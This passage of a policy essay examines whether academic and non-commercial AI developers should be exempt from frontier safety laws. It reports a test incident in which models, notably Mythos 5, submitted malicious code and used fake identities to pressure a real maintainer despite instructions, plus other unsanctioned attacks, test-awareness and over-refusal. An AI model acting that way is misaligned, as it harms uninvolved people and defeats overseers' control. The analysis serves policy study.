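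"Laundering" implies that somebody planned the move from research to business to avoid the law. The public evidence mostly shows that material made this move, and reveals little about anyone's intentions. An exemption can fail even if nobody intended to avoid the law. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that LAION could rely on a copyright exception for scientific research when it copied a photographer's picture, even though companies later used the data set commercially. The court looked only at what LAION did. If a safety law works the same way, a university can stay exempt when a company turns its model into a product, and the law needs a separate rule for the company.

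### Ways to exploit the EU exemption

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They sort the possibilities under the EU AI Act into three groups:

- staying outside the Act's scope, for example by having a person outside the EU make the final decision on the basis of an AI system's output
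- claiming an exemption, such as the ones for scientific research and open-source software
- moving into a less regulated category, for example by distilling a large model into one below the compute threshold

They describe three ways a company could misuse the exemption for models whose sole purpose is scientific research. It could claim the exemption but publish nothing useful to other scientists. It could use research jobs and patents to keep talent and ideas away from competitors, then start selling once it dominates the market. Or it could classify work as research while knowing that some of the data or models will probably "leak" into its products.

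The first two tactics have little to do with safety. The Act does not make the exemption conditional on publication, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, and keeping a dangerous model's weights secret may be the responsible choice. Hoarding talent is a problem for competition policy. The third matters much more for safety, because it would put unregulated work into products. But a company that sells the research model itself would normally have a provider's duties from then on. The harder cases involve data, outputs or smaller models derived from the exempt one, since regulators may not be able to trace where they came from.

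The paper lists possible tactics, and Yew and colleagues say there is little evidence so far that anyone has used them. The motive is also uncertain. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which would matter to a small company but is less than half a per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. A leading developer would have more reason to avoid delay or disclosure than to avoid that cost.

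Two precedents suggest that courts might look at what an organisation does, not just whether it is labelled scientific or non-profit. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exception to the international rules on whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research, mainly because the number of whales was out of proportion to the stated aims. The court did not treat the sale of the meat as decisive. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a US appeals court held that a university could not escape a patent claim just because it was a non-profit, since research is part of a university's ordinary business.

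### Duties that begin on transfer

Under New York's 2025 bill, if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model and kept none for itself, the recipient would have become the model's large developer. The version that passed in June 2025 kept this rule, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A company that bought all the rights to a university's frontier model would have needed a safety protocol, test records and a yearly audit, even if it had never trained a model.

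The 2026 text has no such rule. The New York State Senate's replacement article defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) therefore concludes that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not covered.

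Suppose a university in New York trains a frontier model as exempt research, and a company that has never trained one wants to build a product with it:

| What the company gets | Its duties under the 2025 bill | Its duties under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| All rights in the model | Those of a large developer | None |
| An exclusive licence, while the university keeps ownership | None | None |
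| Weights that the university has published | None | None |
| The model's answers, to train a smaller model | Those of a large developer, if it passes the spending tests | Only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations |

In the first two cases the university might itself have duties, because selling a model is hard to describe as academic research. But a university that has sold all its rights cannot control how the company uses the model. The company's position under the 2026 text would be less clear if it fine-tuned the model first. The text counts the original training run towards the threshold, but it also refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that only the company's own training counts.

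The 2025 rule covered only one of the four cases. A university could easily have avoided it by keeping a minor right, such as permission to use the model in teaching, so that the transfer was no longer complete. A transfer could also have been incomplete by accident. Parolini points out that students who write code for a research project without a contract usually keep the copyright in it, so a university may not own everything it is trying to sell.

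Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* keeps a small part of the idea by requiring a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement with the state whenever ownership of a frontier model is transferred. This helps officials track sales between big companies, but it doesn't cover exempt universities, which file no disclosure statement.

A better rule would impose duties on whoever first offers an exempt model to the public or uses it in a business, whatever rights they hold. The main objection is that a small company hosting a university's model may know little about how the university trained it. Lawmakers could address this by limiting the heavier duties to companies above a revenue threshold and requiring the university to hand over its records.

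### Testing again before a change of use

A law could also require new tests when the use of a model changes. New York requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but a research model that becomes a commercial product with the same weights has not been modified. The final version of SB 1047 handled this better because it required developers to assess the risks before using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation.

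A research model's old test results may not apply well to its use as a product. A university might have tested its model with a few trusted users and no internet access, while a company plans to connect it to email and payment systems. People may also have found better ways to draw out the model's abilities since the first tests.

A change of licence does not always justify the expense of new tests. When Microsoft changed the licence for Phi-2, anyone could already download the weights, so further tests could not have kept the model away from a malicious user. For open weights, the important moment is when outsiders first receive a copy, even under a research-only licence. LLaMA leaked within a week of its first release to outside researchers, so a rule that required testing only before commercial use would have applied too late.

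### Affiliates and records

Rules on affiliates stop a company from dividing itself into a research body and a business to avoid a threshold. New York's 2025 bill went further. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated organisations jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability, and if that structure would have prevented the state from recovering penalties. The section on violations in the 2026 text has no equivalent. Both kinds of rule depend on control, so they would apply to the OpenAI Foundation and its company but not to Stability AI and the University of Munich, which were independent of each other.

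Record-keeping would help in more of these situations, and it costs much less than an audit. The 2025 bill required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Exempt universities did not have to keep any. Lawmakers could waive the other duties for exempt developers but still require a short file on each frontier model, covering its training data, test results, licence changes and everyone who has received the weights. The file would go with the model to any company that took it over.

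Many research groups would need help with this. Parolini reports that almost 70 per cent of respondents at a 2025 workshop for research software engineers said their institutions offered no training or advice on licences. The respondents were a small, self-selected group, so the true figure could be quite different. A university that can afford a frontier training run can probably also afford someone to keep the records. But the records would not help much after a leak, because people who copy stolen weights are unlikely to check them.

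## Does commercial status track risk?

A lawmaker might exempt universities to protect science or to spare them paperwork, however dangerous their models are. But people also defend these exemptions on safety grounds, arguing that a model nobody sells is usually less dangerous than a product. The argument has four premises:

1. Products reach far more people than research models do, so more people can misuse them.
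2. Profit and competition push companies to release models too early.
3. Universities cannot train the most capable models.
4. Universities already supervise their research.

All four are partly true, but they support an exemption much less than they seem to.

### Testing the premises

Commercial products have more users than academic models. A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions, while a university model would be very successful with a hundred thousand. But every request to a hosted chatbot goes through the company's servers, where the company can refuse it, record it or close the user's account. A research group that publishes its model's weights can do none of this, and it can't take the weights back if it discovers a problem. The hosted chatbot may therefore be safer, even with far more users.

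Competition gives both companies and academic researchers a reason to hurry. Researchers compete for priority, publications and grants, and often complain about the pressure to publish quickly. A company also has some reasons to wait that a university lacks, because a scandal could drive away customers and its weights are worth more if nobody else has them. Anthropic, for example, offers its model Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme for defensive cyber security work (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). It isn't obvious which set of pressures leads to more premature releases.

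The premise about capability is the most accurate of the four, since a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million. But the American laws apply only above that threshold, so a university that can't afford such a run doesn't need an exemption, and the premise doesn't describe a university that has completed one. Universities' lack of money therefore explains why an exemption would rarely matter, but it isn't a reason to think the few exempted models would be harmless.

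A university can also get a capable model without training one from scratch, by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it for a small fraction of what it cost to train. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the closed models that leading companies had released four to seven months earlier.

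Some companies, like universities, develop models without having a product. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a research-stage company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. Such a company could train models as capable as any other developer's.

Universities supervise research, but mostly for dangers other than those posed by AI models. Ethics boards protect the people who take part in studies, and training a model on text usually involves no participants. Biosafety committees oversee laboratory work with organisms and genetic material. The US government's 2024 policy on hazardous biological research encouraged institutions to oversee purely computational work too, but didn't require it. Peer reviewers might notice a danger, but researchers have often posted the model online by the time reviewers read the paper.

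Developers often assess the danger themselves. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a research model of viruses. Its developers judged the biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes another virus model, whose developers did train it on sequences from human pathogens. They argued that the risk was still low because the model analyses sequences and doesn't generate new ones. Both judgements may well be right, but if self-assessment is the main form of supervision, it is no stricter than what companies do.

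### Breaking down expected harm

The premises concern different things (how many people use a model, how carefully its developer behaves, what it can do), so it helps to separate them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of each way an attack could unfold by the harm it would do, then adding up the results. A simpler version is enough to compare a product with a research model:

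**Expected harm per year = A × S × C × D**

- A, for access, is the number of people who try to use the model for a serious attack in a year.
- S, for safeguards, is the share of those people whom the safeguards fail to stop.
- C, for capability, is the amount by which the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success.
- D, for severity, is the damage that a successful attack does.

Selling a model has no effect on D, which depends on the type of attack and on how well hospitals, police and network engineers respond. It has no direct effect on C either, because the weights are the same before and after the sale. The prospect of sales does affect C indirectly, because companies fund larger training runs when they expect revenue. This is why the most capable models mostly come from companies.

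Commercial status has an uncertain effect on who uses a model. Advertising brings in users, but a price keeps some away, and payment usually leaves a record that criminals would prefer to avoid. A free download may attract fewer users overall but more who intend harm.

Selling a model probably makes the most difference to its safeguards, and mostly in a way that counts against an exemption. A company that charges for access has to control access, so it usually runs the model on its own servers, where it can add filters and monitoring. A university could do the same, but it would have to pay for the servers without income from users, and publishing the weights is much cheaper. Some companies publish their weights too, so this is only a tendency.

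### A toy example

Suppose a company offers a chatbot with 200 million users. One user in a million tries to use it for a serious attack, and the safeguards stop 99 per cent of these attempts. A university publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, and 100,000 people download it. Help from either model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack does $1 billion of damage. All these figures are invented.

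If the people who download the research model are no more malicious than the chatbot's users, the research model is much safer. On average, it would have 0.1 attackers a year and an expected harm of $1 million, compared with $20 million for the chatbot.

But the company has turned away 198 would-be attackers, and some of them will look for another model. If 10 per cent of them switch to the university's, the result reverses:

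| | Guarded product | Research model, nobody switches | Research model, 10% switch | Same, but one-fifth as capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users or downloads | 200 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Attackers per year (A) | 200 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Share not stopped (S) | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Added chance of success (C) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Damage (D) | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
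| Expected harm | $20m | $1m | $199m | $40m |

The two models are equally dangerous when about 1 per cent of the blocked attackers switch to the research model, because 0.1 + 198 × 0.0096 ≈ 2, the number who get past the company's safeguards. If the research model is only a fifth as capable, the break-even point rises to 5 per cent. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends heavily on how determined attackers are, which nobody knows very well. Impulsive attackers may give up when a chatbot refuses, but people capable of causing a catastrophe are presumably more patient and so more likely to switch.

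The example exaggerates the research model's danger if other unguarded models already exist. Attackers turned away by the company could have used one of those instead, so the university's model would add little risk unless it was more capable. Later drafts of SB 1047 made a similar allowance.

The table has no row for whether anyone pays. If the university charged $20 for the download and changed nothing else, the model would become commercial, but its expected harm would stay about the same or fall slightly. If the university instead kept the weights private and offered free access through a website with safeguards, the model would still be non-commercial but far less dangerous.

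### A research test that affected real people

The formula covers only misuse. A model can also cause harm by acting in ways that nobody asked for. That risk depends on how often people run the model with access to the outside world and how well they contain it, not on how many users are malicious. Non-commercial researchers can also contain a model poorly.

In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on a cyber security challenge in a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. Its *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

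The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes internet access as standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. The institute accepts that its choices helped to cause the behaviour, but notes that the behaviour also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

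In October, the institute published a longer investigation into whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could not reach anyone. Even with 16 such edits, it carried on with the attack in every sample they observed. When they separately asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

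Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated challenges to see whether other models behaved similarly. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six models in 8 per cent or fewer. Anthropic's newer models almost never did it, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

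The incident involved no customer, but Anthropic was already offering Mythos 5 by invitation. An advocate of an academic exemption could fairly reply that the dangerous model was a commercial one, made by a company. The incident is better evidence about the risks of research use. Researchers testing a model's limits often turn off the safeguards that protect the public, which can make the model more dangerous in a laboratory than in a product.

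Other cases fit the same pattern. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests that the institute ran before OpenAI released the model, so the behaviour was present before the public could use it. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might act differently if it thought they were real. Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which a configuration error connected its models to the internet during tests, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. OpenAI and Meta have also had incidents. All these developers are companies, but that may only be because few universities have models this capable.

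### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in Palo Alto, is a clearer example of a non-commercial developer whose model raises questions about misuse. It launched the DNA model Evo 2 with the chip company Nvidia in February 2025, as Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reported. Scientists at Stanford and two University of California campuses also worked on the model. It learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Scientists use it to identify mutations that cause disease and to design new sequences.

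The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. At six operations per parameter per letter, that comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations:

- about one forty-fifth of the American threshold of 10^26
- less than a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25
- about 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's rescinded order

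The state laws would probably not cover a model trained only on DNA, even if it were large enough. A biological model can also far exceed the lower threshold without being unusual. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that one protein model from 2023 already exceeded it by a factor of six.

Evo 2's developers took precautions that no AI safety law required. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year, says they left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as plants and animals, including humans) out of the training data. They confirmed that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. When they tested whether it could generate the proteins of dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". They add that future models will need further work as they become more capable.

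Leaving out data makes sense for a biological model. A chatbot can refuse a request, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models cannot recognize a user's intentions or refuse, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Refusals would not help much with published weights anyway. Restoring knowledge that was left out of training is harder than removing refusals, but AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models, though effective, might not survive fine-tuning.

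GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* judges the current risk of misuse of Evo 2 to be most likely low, even if someone weakened its safeguards, because other public biological models already outperform it. Policy researchers worry more about future models. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites Evo 2 as a sign that future tools could help people develop more harmful pathogens.

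Evo 2 is also a good test of the claim that the scientific community already provides enough supervision. Its developers published the code, training data and weights about a year before the paper appeared in *Nature*. By the time it appeared, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times, so the journal's reviewers could not have undone the release if they had found a serious danger. The model's safety depended on its developers' own judgement, which appears to have been good.

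Commercial developers have made similar choices. Google DeepMind's public server for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, does not accept certain viral proteins, and EvolutionaryScale filtered viruses from the training data of its open protein model. Some academic groups have decided that their models don't need such filtering. Knowing that a biological model came from a non-profit therefore doesn't help much in predicting which precautions its developers took.

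### The security of weights

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to prevent their theft. RAND, an American research organisation, sorted defences into five levels in 2024, from those that would stop an amateur to those that might stop the most capable governments. No public survey seems to compare universities with AI companies using these levels, so the evidence on how their security compares is mostly indirect.

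Universities are at a disadvantage in security because their networks are open by design, students and visitors come and go, and many groups share the same computers, often across several institutions. In May 2020 intruders used stolen login details to break into academic supercomputers in several European countries, and some of the machines had to go offline. In some cases the attackers were apparently trying to mine cryptocurrency, but similar access might have let them copy a model.

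Companies usually have more security staff than universities and a stronger financial motive to protect their models, because a stolen model may soon help a competitor. But they are also more attractive targets, and selling a model can create new ways for it to leak. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a model that Mistral had not published. A university avoids this risk if it never gives its weights to anyone, but not if it shares them with a few trusted laboratories. Meta's LLaMA leaked within a week of being shared with researchers.

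After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This took several teams about two months, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A university department with two system administrators could not easily put the same effort into careful testing.

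A university model with unpublished weights is probably easier to steal than a leading company's model, though fewer people may try. This is a reason to keep security duties for universities even if a law exempts them from other requirements. That reason doesn't apply if a university plans to publish the weights, since nobody needs to steal them.

### What incident counts can show

If commercial models were more dangerous, one might expect them to cause more incidents. The public AI Incident Database records who built and who used each system, and well-known companies appear in it often. This may not mean that commercial products cause most of the harm, because the database collects mostly news reports, which may favor stories about well-known companies.

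But products also have most of the users. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users causes 1,000 incidents in a year and a research model with 100,000 users causes one. The chatbot's rate is 2 incidents per million users, and the research model's is 10 per million. But the research model's rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single incident. The standard method for rare events (a 95 per cent Poisson interval) gives a range of about 0.25 to 56 per million, so the research model might be much safer than the chatbot or much more dangerous.

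The number of incidents also depends on what one counts. AISI's test in July could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The institute published how many times it ran each model, which allows a fairer comparison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent. Almost no public data on universities and companies includes denominators like these.

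Uneven detection makes the comparison less reliable. A company can search its records for misuse and may publish what it finds, while a person who misuses a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer. Journalists are also more likely to investigate a famous product than an obscure university model.

The laws mainly address catastrophes. Minor incidents, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, are a poor guide to how often catastrophes would happen. Mandatory incident reports could eventually provide better evidence, but New York's exemption also frees universities from filing them, so the state might never find out if university models caused more trouble than companies' models.

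### The AI Alliance's objection

In 2025, the AI Alliance, a group of more than 190 companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI development, criticised the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed that June. It objected that the exemption for universities "does not address safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose". It also complained that the act ignored what models could do and left out small developers however dangerous their models were.

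The Alliance opposed the whole act and was not asking New York to regulate universities. It thought companies' research laboratories might leave the state or stop working with universities there to avoid duties that their academic partners did not have. Its objection about the safety of academic models is sound even if it raised the issue mainly to discredit the bill. Two publicly available models with identical weights are equally useful to a criminal. The 2026 amendments didn't resolve this problem, since they changed which universities qualify and for what research but still made no reference to a model's capabilities.

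The act used a compute threshold, and compute is a rough measure of capability, so the Alliance exaggerated when it claimed that the act ignored capabilities "entirely". It would have been fairer to say that compute is a poor measure, which raises the question of what a law should measure instead.

### Capability, compute and openness

Capability is the closest of the three to the danger. But a developer can't test for it before training, which is part of why SB 1047's exemption failed, and it is hard to define. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. It finds that Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons but does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed them. Read literally, the higher threshold would already cover many models, though Anthropic does not appear to read it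 that way. A legislature would probably have at least as much trouble defining capability as this leading company has.

A capability measure also does not show what a model tends to do. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 per cent of samples in the simulated challenges. The successor seems unlikely to have been so much less able to do it, so the difference must come mostly from its inclinations or from its suspicion that it was being tested.

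Compute is easier to check early, but fixed thresholds go out of date as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends letting regulators change them quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. King thinks this is a mistake because developers may learn to get the same capabilities from less computation. He would let officials lower it too, and would also cover any model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

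Compute thresholds work worst for specialised models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that rules designed for very large chatbots may have little effect on biological tools, although some of these tools could make deadlier attacks possible. Evo 2 and most other biological models are far below the thresholds. Lowering the general threshold to cover them would also cover many harmless chatbots, so a separate threshold for biological models makes more sense.

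Openness predicts whether safeguards will last and whether a developer can correct a mistake. It is also easy to check, by seeing whether the weights are online. But openness alone doesn't indicate what a model can do. Most open models are too weak to help cause a catastrophe, and closed models can still be dangerous, as the July test demonstrated. A measure of risk also leaves out the benefits of openness, such as letting outside researchers examine a model for faults that its developer missed.

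Four examples show how these measures differ from commercial status:

| Model | For sale? | Over 10^26 operations? | Dangerous capabilities? | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small customer-service chatbot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evo 2 | No | No | Few, by its developers' tests | Yes |
| Company's most advanced model, used only internally | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| Large university model, weaker than public ones | No | Yes | No more than public ones | Either |

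A law based on sale would cover only the chatbot. A law based on compute would cover the last two models, one of which adds little danger, and a law based on openness would cover Evo 2 and possibly the university's model. Only a capability test, which someone would have to run first, would separate the company's internal model from the university's.

Capability and openness together are a good measure of risk, though no single measure is enough. Whether an open model is worrying depends on whether it has dangerous capabilities, not on who made it. Compute is most useful earlier, for deciding which developers have to test their models. Once a law takes account of all three, knowing whether a model is for sale adds little information about its risk. Companies train most of the largest models, but a compute threshold already identifies those models.

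Revenue is the closest proxy for commercial status in the current American thresholds, and it has the same weakness. To stop companies with no sales from escaping the FRONTIER Act's top tier, King proposes that exceeding either the revenue or the spending threshold should be enough to qualify. This would cover those companies, but it could also put universities in the top tier. A private university with $6 billion in yearly revenue, mostly from its hospitals, takes in $18 billion over three years, well above the $5 billion threshold. If it trained one frontier model, it would be in the same tier as the largest AI companies and need an outside assessment every six months. A threshold based only on spending would avoid this.

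## Whether models that are not for sale need the same testing

Whether a developer sells a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and therefore to which tests it needs. But tests serve several purposes, and some make little sense for a model that nobody uses as a product.

### Four purposes of testing

- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by planning a cyberattack or correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Testers want the model's best performance, so they may first train it to stop refusing.
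- Safeguard tests measure how often refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful requests.
- Security checks are searches for ways to steal or alter the weights, and for ways the model could reach outside systems during an experiment.
- Reliability and fairness tests measure whether the model's answers are correct, and whether it serves different groups of people equally well.

A developer needs to test a model for dangerous capabilities as soon as the model exists, because it can't decide how well to protect the weights without knowing what a thief would gain. The developer's own staff also use the model before anyone else does. In UK AISI's tests of July 2026, models attacked real people though no customer had asked them to. A university should therefore test at intervals during training, and check both what the model can do and what it tends to do with tools.

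Security has to start during training, since partly trained weights are already worth stealing. Even a university that plans to publish its weights needs to secure them at least until the capability tests are finished, because it may decide against publishing after seeing the results.

Safeguard tests can usually wait until outsiders get access, but "outsiders" can include people within the same institution. A model used only by six researchers in one laboratory needs little more than limits on its tools, while a campus chatbot for 40,000 students needs nearly the same safeguards as a public one, even if nobody outside the university can use it.

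Reliability and fairness tests can wait until people rely on a model's answers. A university hospital needs them as soon as its doctors start to act on those answers, even if the model is free, but a historian of science who studies the model's mistakes doesn't need them. Whether a model is sold is a better guide to the need for these tests than to the need for tests with other purposes, because customers usually rely on what they buy.

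### Equal rigour or lighter rules

The case for testing academic models as rigorously as commercial ones is strongest when a university publishes its model's weights. Because such a release is irreversible, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses the importance of everything a developer does beforehand. OpenAI was able to withdraw an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o, a hosted model, excessively flattering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from later that year. By this reasoning, a university that gives its model away needs better capability tests than a company that sells access to a hosted model.

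The best argument against requiring the same testing is that most university models are weaker than models anyone can already download, so an exhaustive search for dangers would add little. OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares this version with three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and concludes that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models. The researchers didn't fine-tune the other three models in the same way, so the comparison was more likely to overstate the danger gpt-oss added than to understate it.

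A university whose model trails the best open ones could run a shorter version of this comparison, but couldn't skip it. Repeated comparisons with the latest open model also let each release be slightly more dangerous than the last, which is the same weakness as in SB 1047's baseline.

People who want lighter rules argue that academic groups have little money for testing, and that outsiders can study an open model and find faults its developer missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous". But finding out whether a model meets that condition requires a dangerous-capability test, and if this is left to outside researchers, they may find the problem too late.

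*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying each release to concrete criteria that a developer can test, and delaying any model that fails. This would suit universities reasonably well, since a weak model could pass quickly. The argument for lighter rules is much stronger for reliability tests, outside audits and paperwork than for capability tests. A university could skip all the tests meant for customers and still have a duty to the public to run the same capability tests as a company.

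### What testing costs

Automated tests are often cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (April 2025) estimated that running Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, cost $1.57 with DeepSeek-R1 and $197 with GPT-4.5. Tests of agents, in which a model uses tools over many steps, cost more. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of programming tasks, cost over $2,200 with the most expensive model in *EarlyEval* (2026). *Risky-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a safety benchmark of about 1,000 agent runs at $50 to $500 per model, although its token counts and prices imply about $1,050 for the most expensive model.

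*The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that costs like these strain small academic groups and have helped better-funded private testing firms take over some of the work. This is a fair complaint from a group that wants to compare 30 models, but a much weaker one from a university that has just spent $170 million training a single model.

A rough budget for that university might look like this, with invented but plausible quantities:

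- 20 agent tests, ten passes each, at $2,200 a pass: $440,000
- 20 attempts to fine-tune the model for harm, each using 512 chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour: about $490,000
- six specialists for six months, at $250,000 a year each: $750,000

The total is about $1.7 million, or 1 per cent of the training cost. It excludes laboratory trials in which volunteers attempt biological tasks with and without the model's help, which can take months. Even if these trials made testing five times as expensive, it would come to 5 per cent of the training cost.

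Testing costs much more relative to training for a smaller model. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models, in November 2026. The largest has about 375 billion weights but uses 23.6 billion of them for each token, and the university trained it on roughly 17 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or $3.4 million of computing at the rental price used earlier. The same testing programme would cost half as much as the training, because the specialists' salaries don't fall with the model's size. So the objection about cost is strongest for models that the American laws don't cover.

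Cheaper methods exist for some of the testing. *PACE* (2026) predicts a model's scores on four agent benchmarks from its answers to a selection of simpler questions, with an average error below 4 per cent and for less than 1 per cent of the full cost. A university could use a proxy like this during training to decide when to run a full test. It shouldn't use one to clear a model, because the proxy predicts general ability and could miss an unusual skill in virology.

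Test results also depend on how much the testers let the model spend. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) set a cost limit for each run of a security test and tracked how success rose with the budget. A university that stops each attempt at $5 learns very little about what the model could do for an attacker who spends $5,000.

### Who could test a university's model

UK AISI is the obvious candidate. It publishes Inspect, the free testing software that *Beyond Success Rate* used, and it has worked with non-commercial developers. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, collaborated with the institute on *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether removing dangerous material from training data makes a model safer. A cloud company donated chips for the filtering work, and the tests of altered models ran on Isambard, a British academic supercomputer.

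The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 it evaluated open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but only after their release, so the results could not affect who had access to the weights.

Government institutes can consult weapons experts and classified information, which a computer science department can't easily do. But neither institute has a general duty to test a university's model on request, and both have plenty of more capable models to examine. If a law required universities to run capability tests, it could fairly entitle them to government help, with a deadline so that a busy institute couldn't delay publication for a year.

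### What non-commercial developers have tested

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the weights, training data and code of its Olmo models. *EvalCards* (2025) examined the reporting for an earlier version, OLMo 2, and found one average safety score for six data sets, with no score for each and no risk assessment. Ai2's report on the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), is much better, with separate results for ten safety benchmarks. Eight of these concern refusals or toxic language, and one concerns social bias.

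The remaining one, WMDP, is the only test of dangerous knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and hacking that could matter to somebody building a weapon. Ai2 used 734 of them. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct answered 66.5 per cent correctly, compared with 57.4 per cent for its OLMo 2 predecessor and 25 per cent for guessing. Chance could explain a gap of up to about 5 points between two models on 734 questions, so the newer one probably knows more. A Chinese open model of similar size, Qwen 3 VL 32B, scored 74.5 per cent, which suggests that Olmo added little to what was already available.

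Ai2 left WMDP out of its headline safety average, so that average could improve even if the model learned more about weapons. WMDP is also multiple-choice, which makes it weak evidence of whether a model could give practical help with weapons. Ai2 ran all ten benchmarks on its models as released, not on altered versions.

The Abu Dhabi team has been frank about its models' faults. *K2-V2* (2025) reports a score of 0.11 out of 1 on harmless questions worded to look dangerous, so the model refused most of them. Ai2 tested the model separately and found that it answered only 5.7 per cent of a similar set.

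In *K2-Horizon*, the team tested each model on 88 chat tasks and tested agents on 311 tasks in simulated browsers, file systems and coding environments. The largest model's overall chat score was 0.901, the same as K2-V2's, but its score for resisting prompts designed to get around refusals was lower (0.918, compared with 0.967) and its score for answering harmless questions was higher (0.800, compared with 0.637). The team says the chat scores are probably too high, because no attacker adapted to the model's replies.

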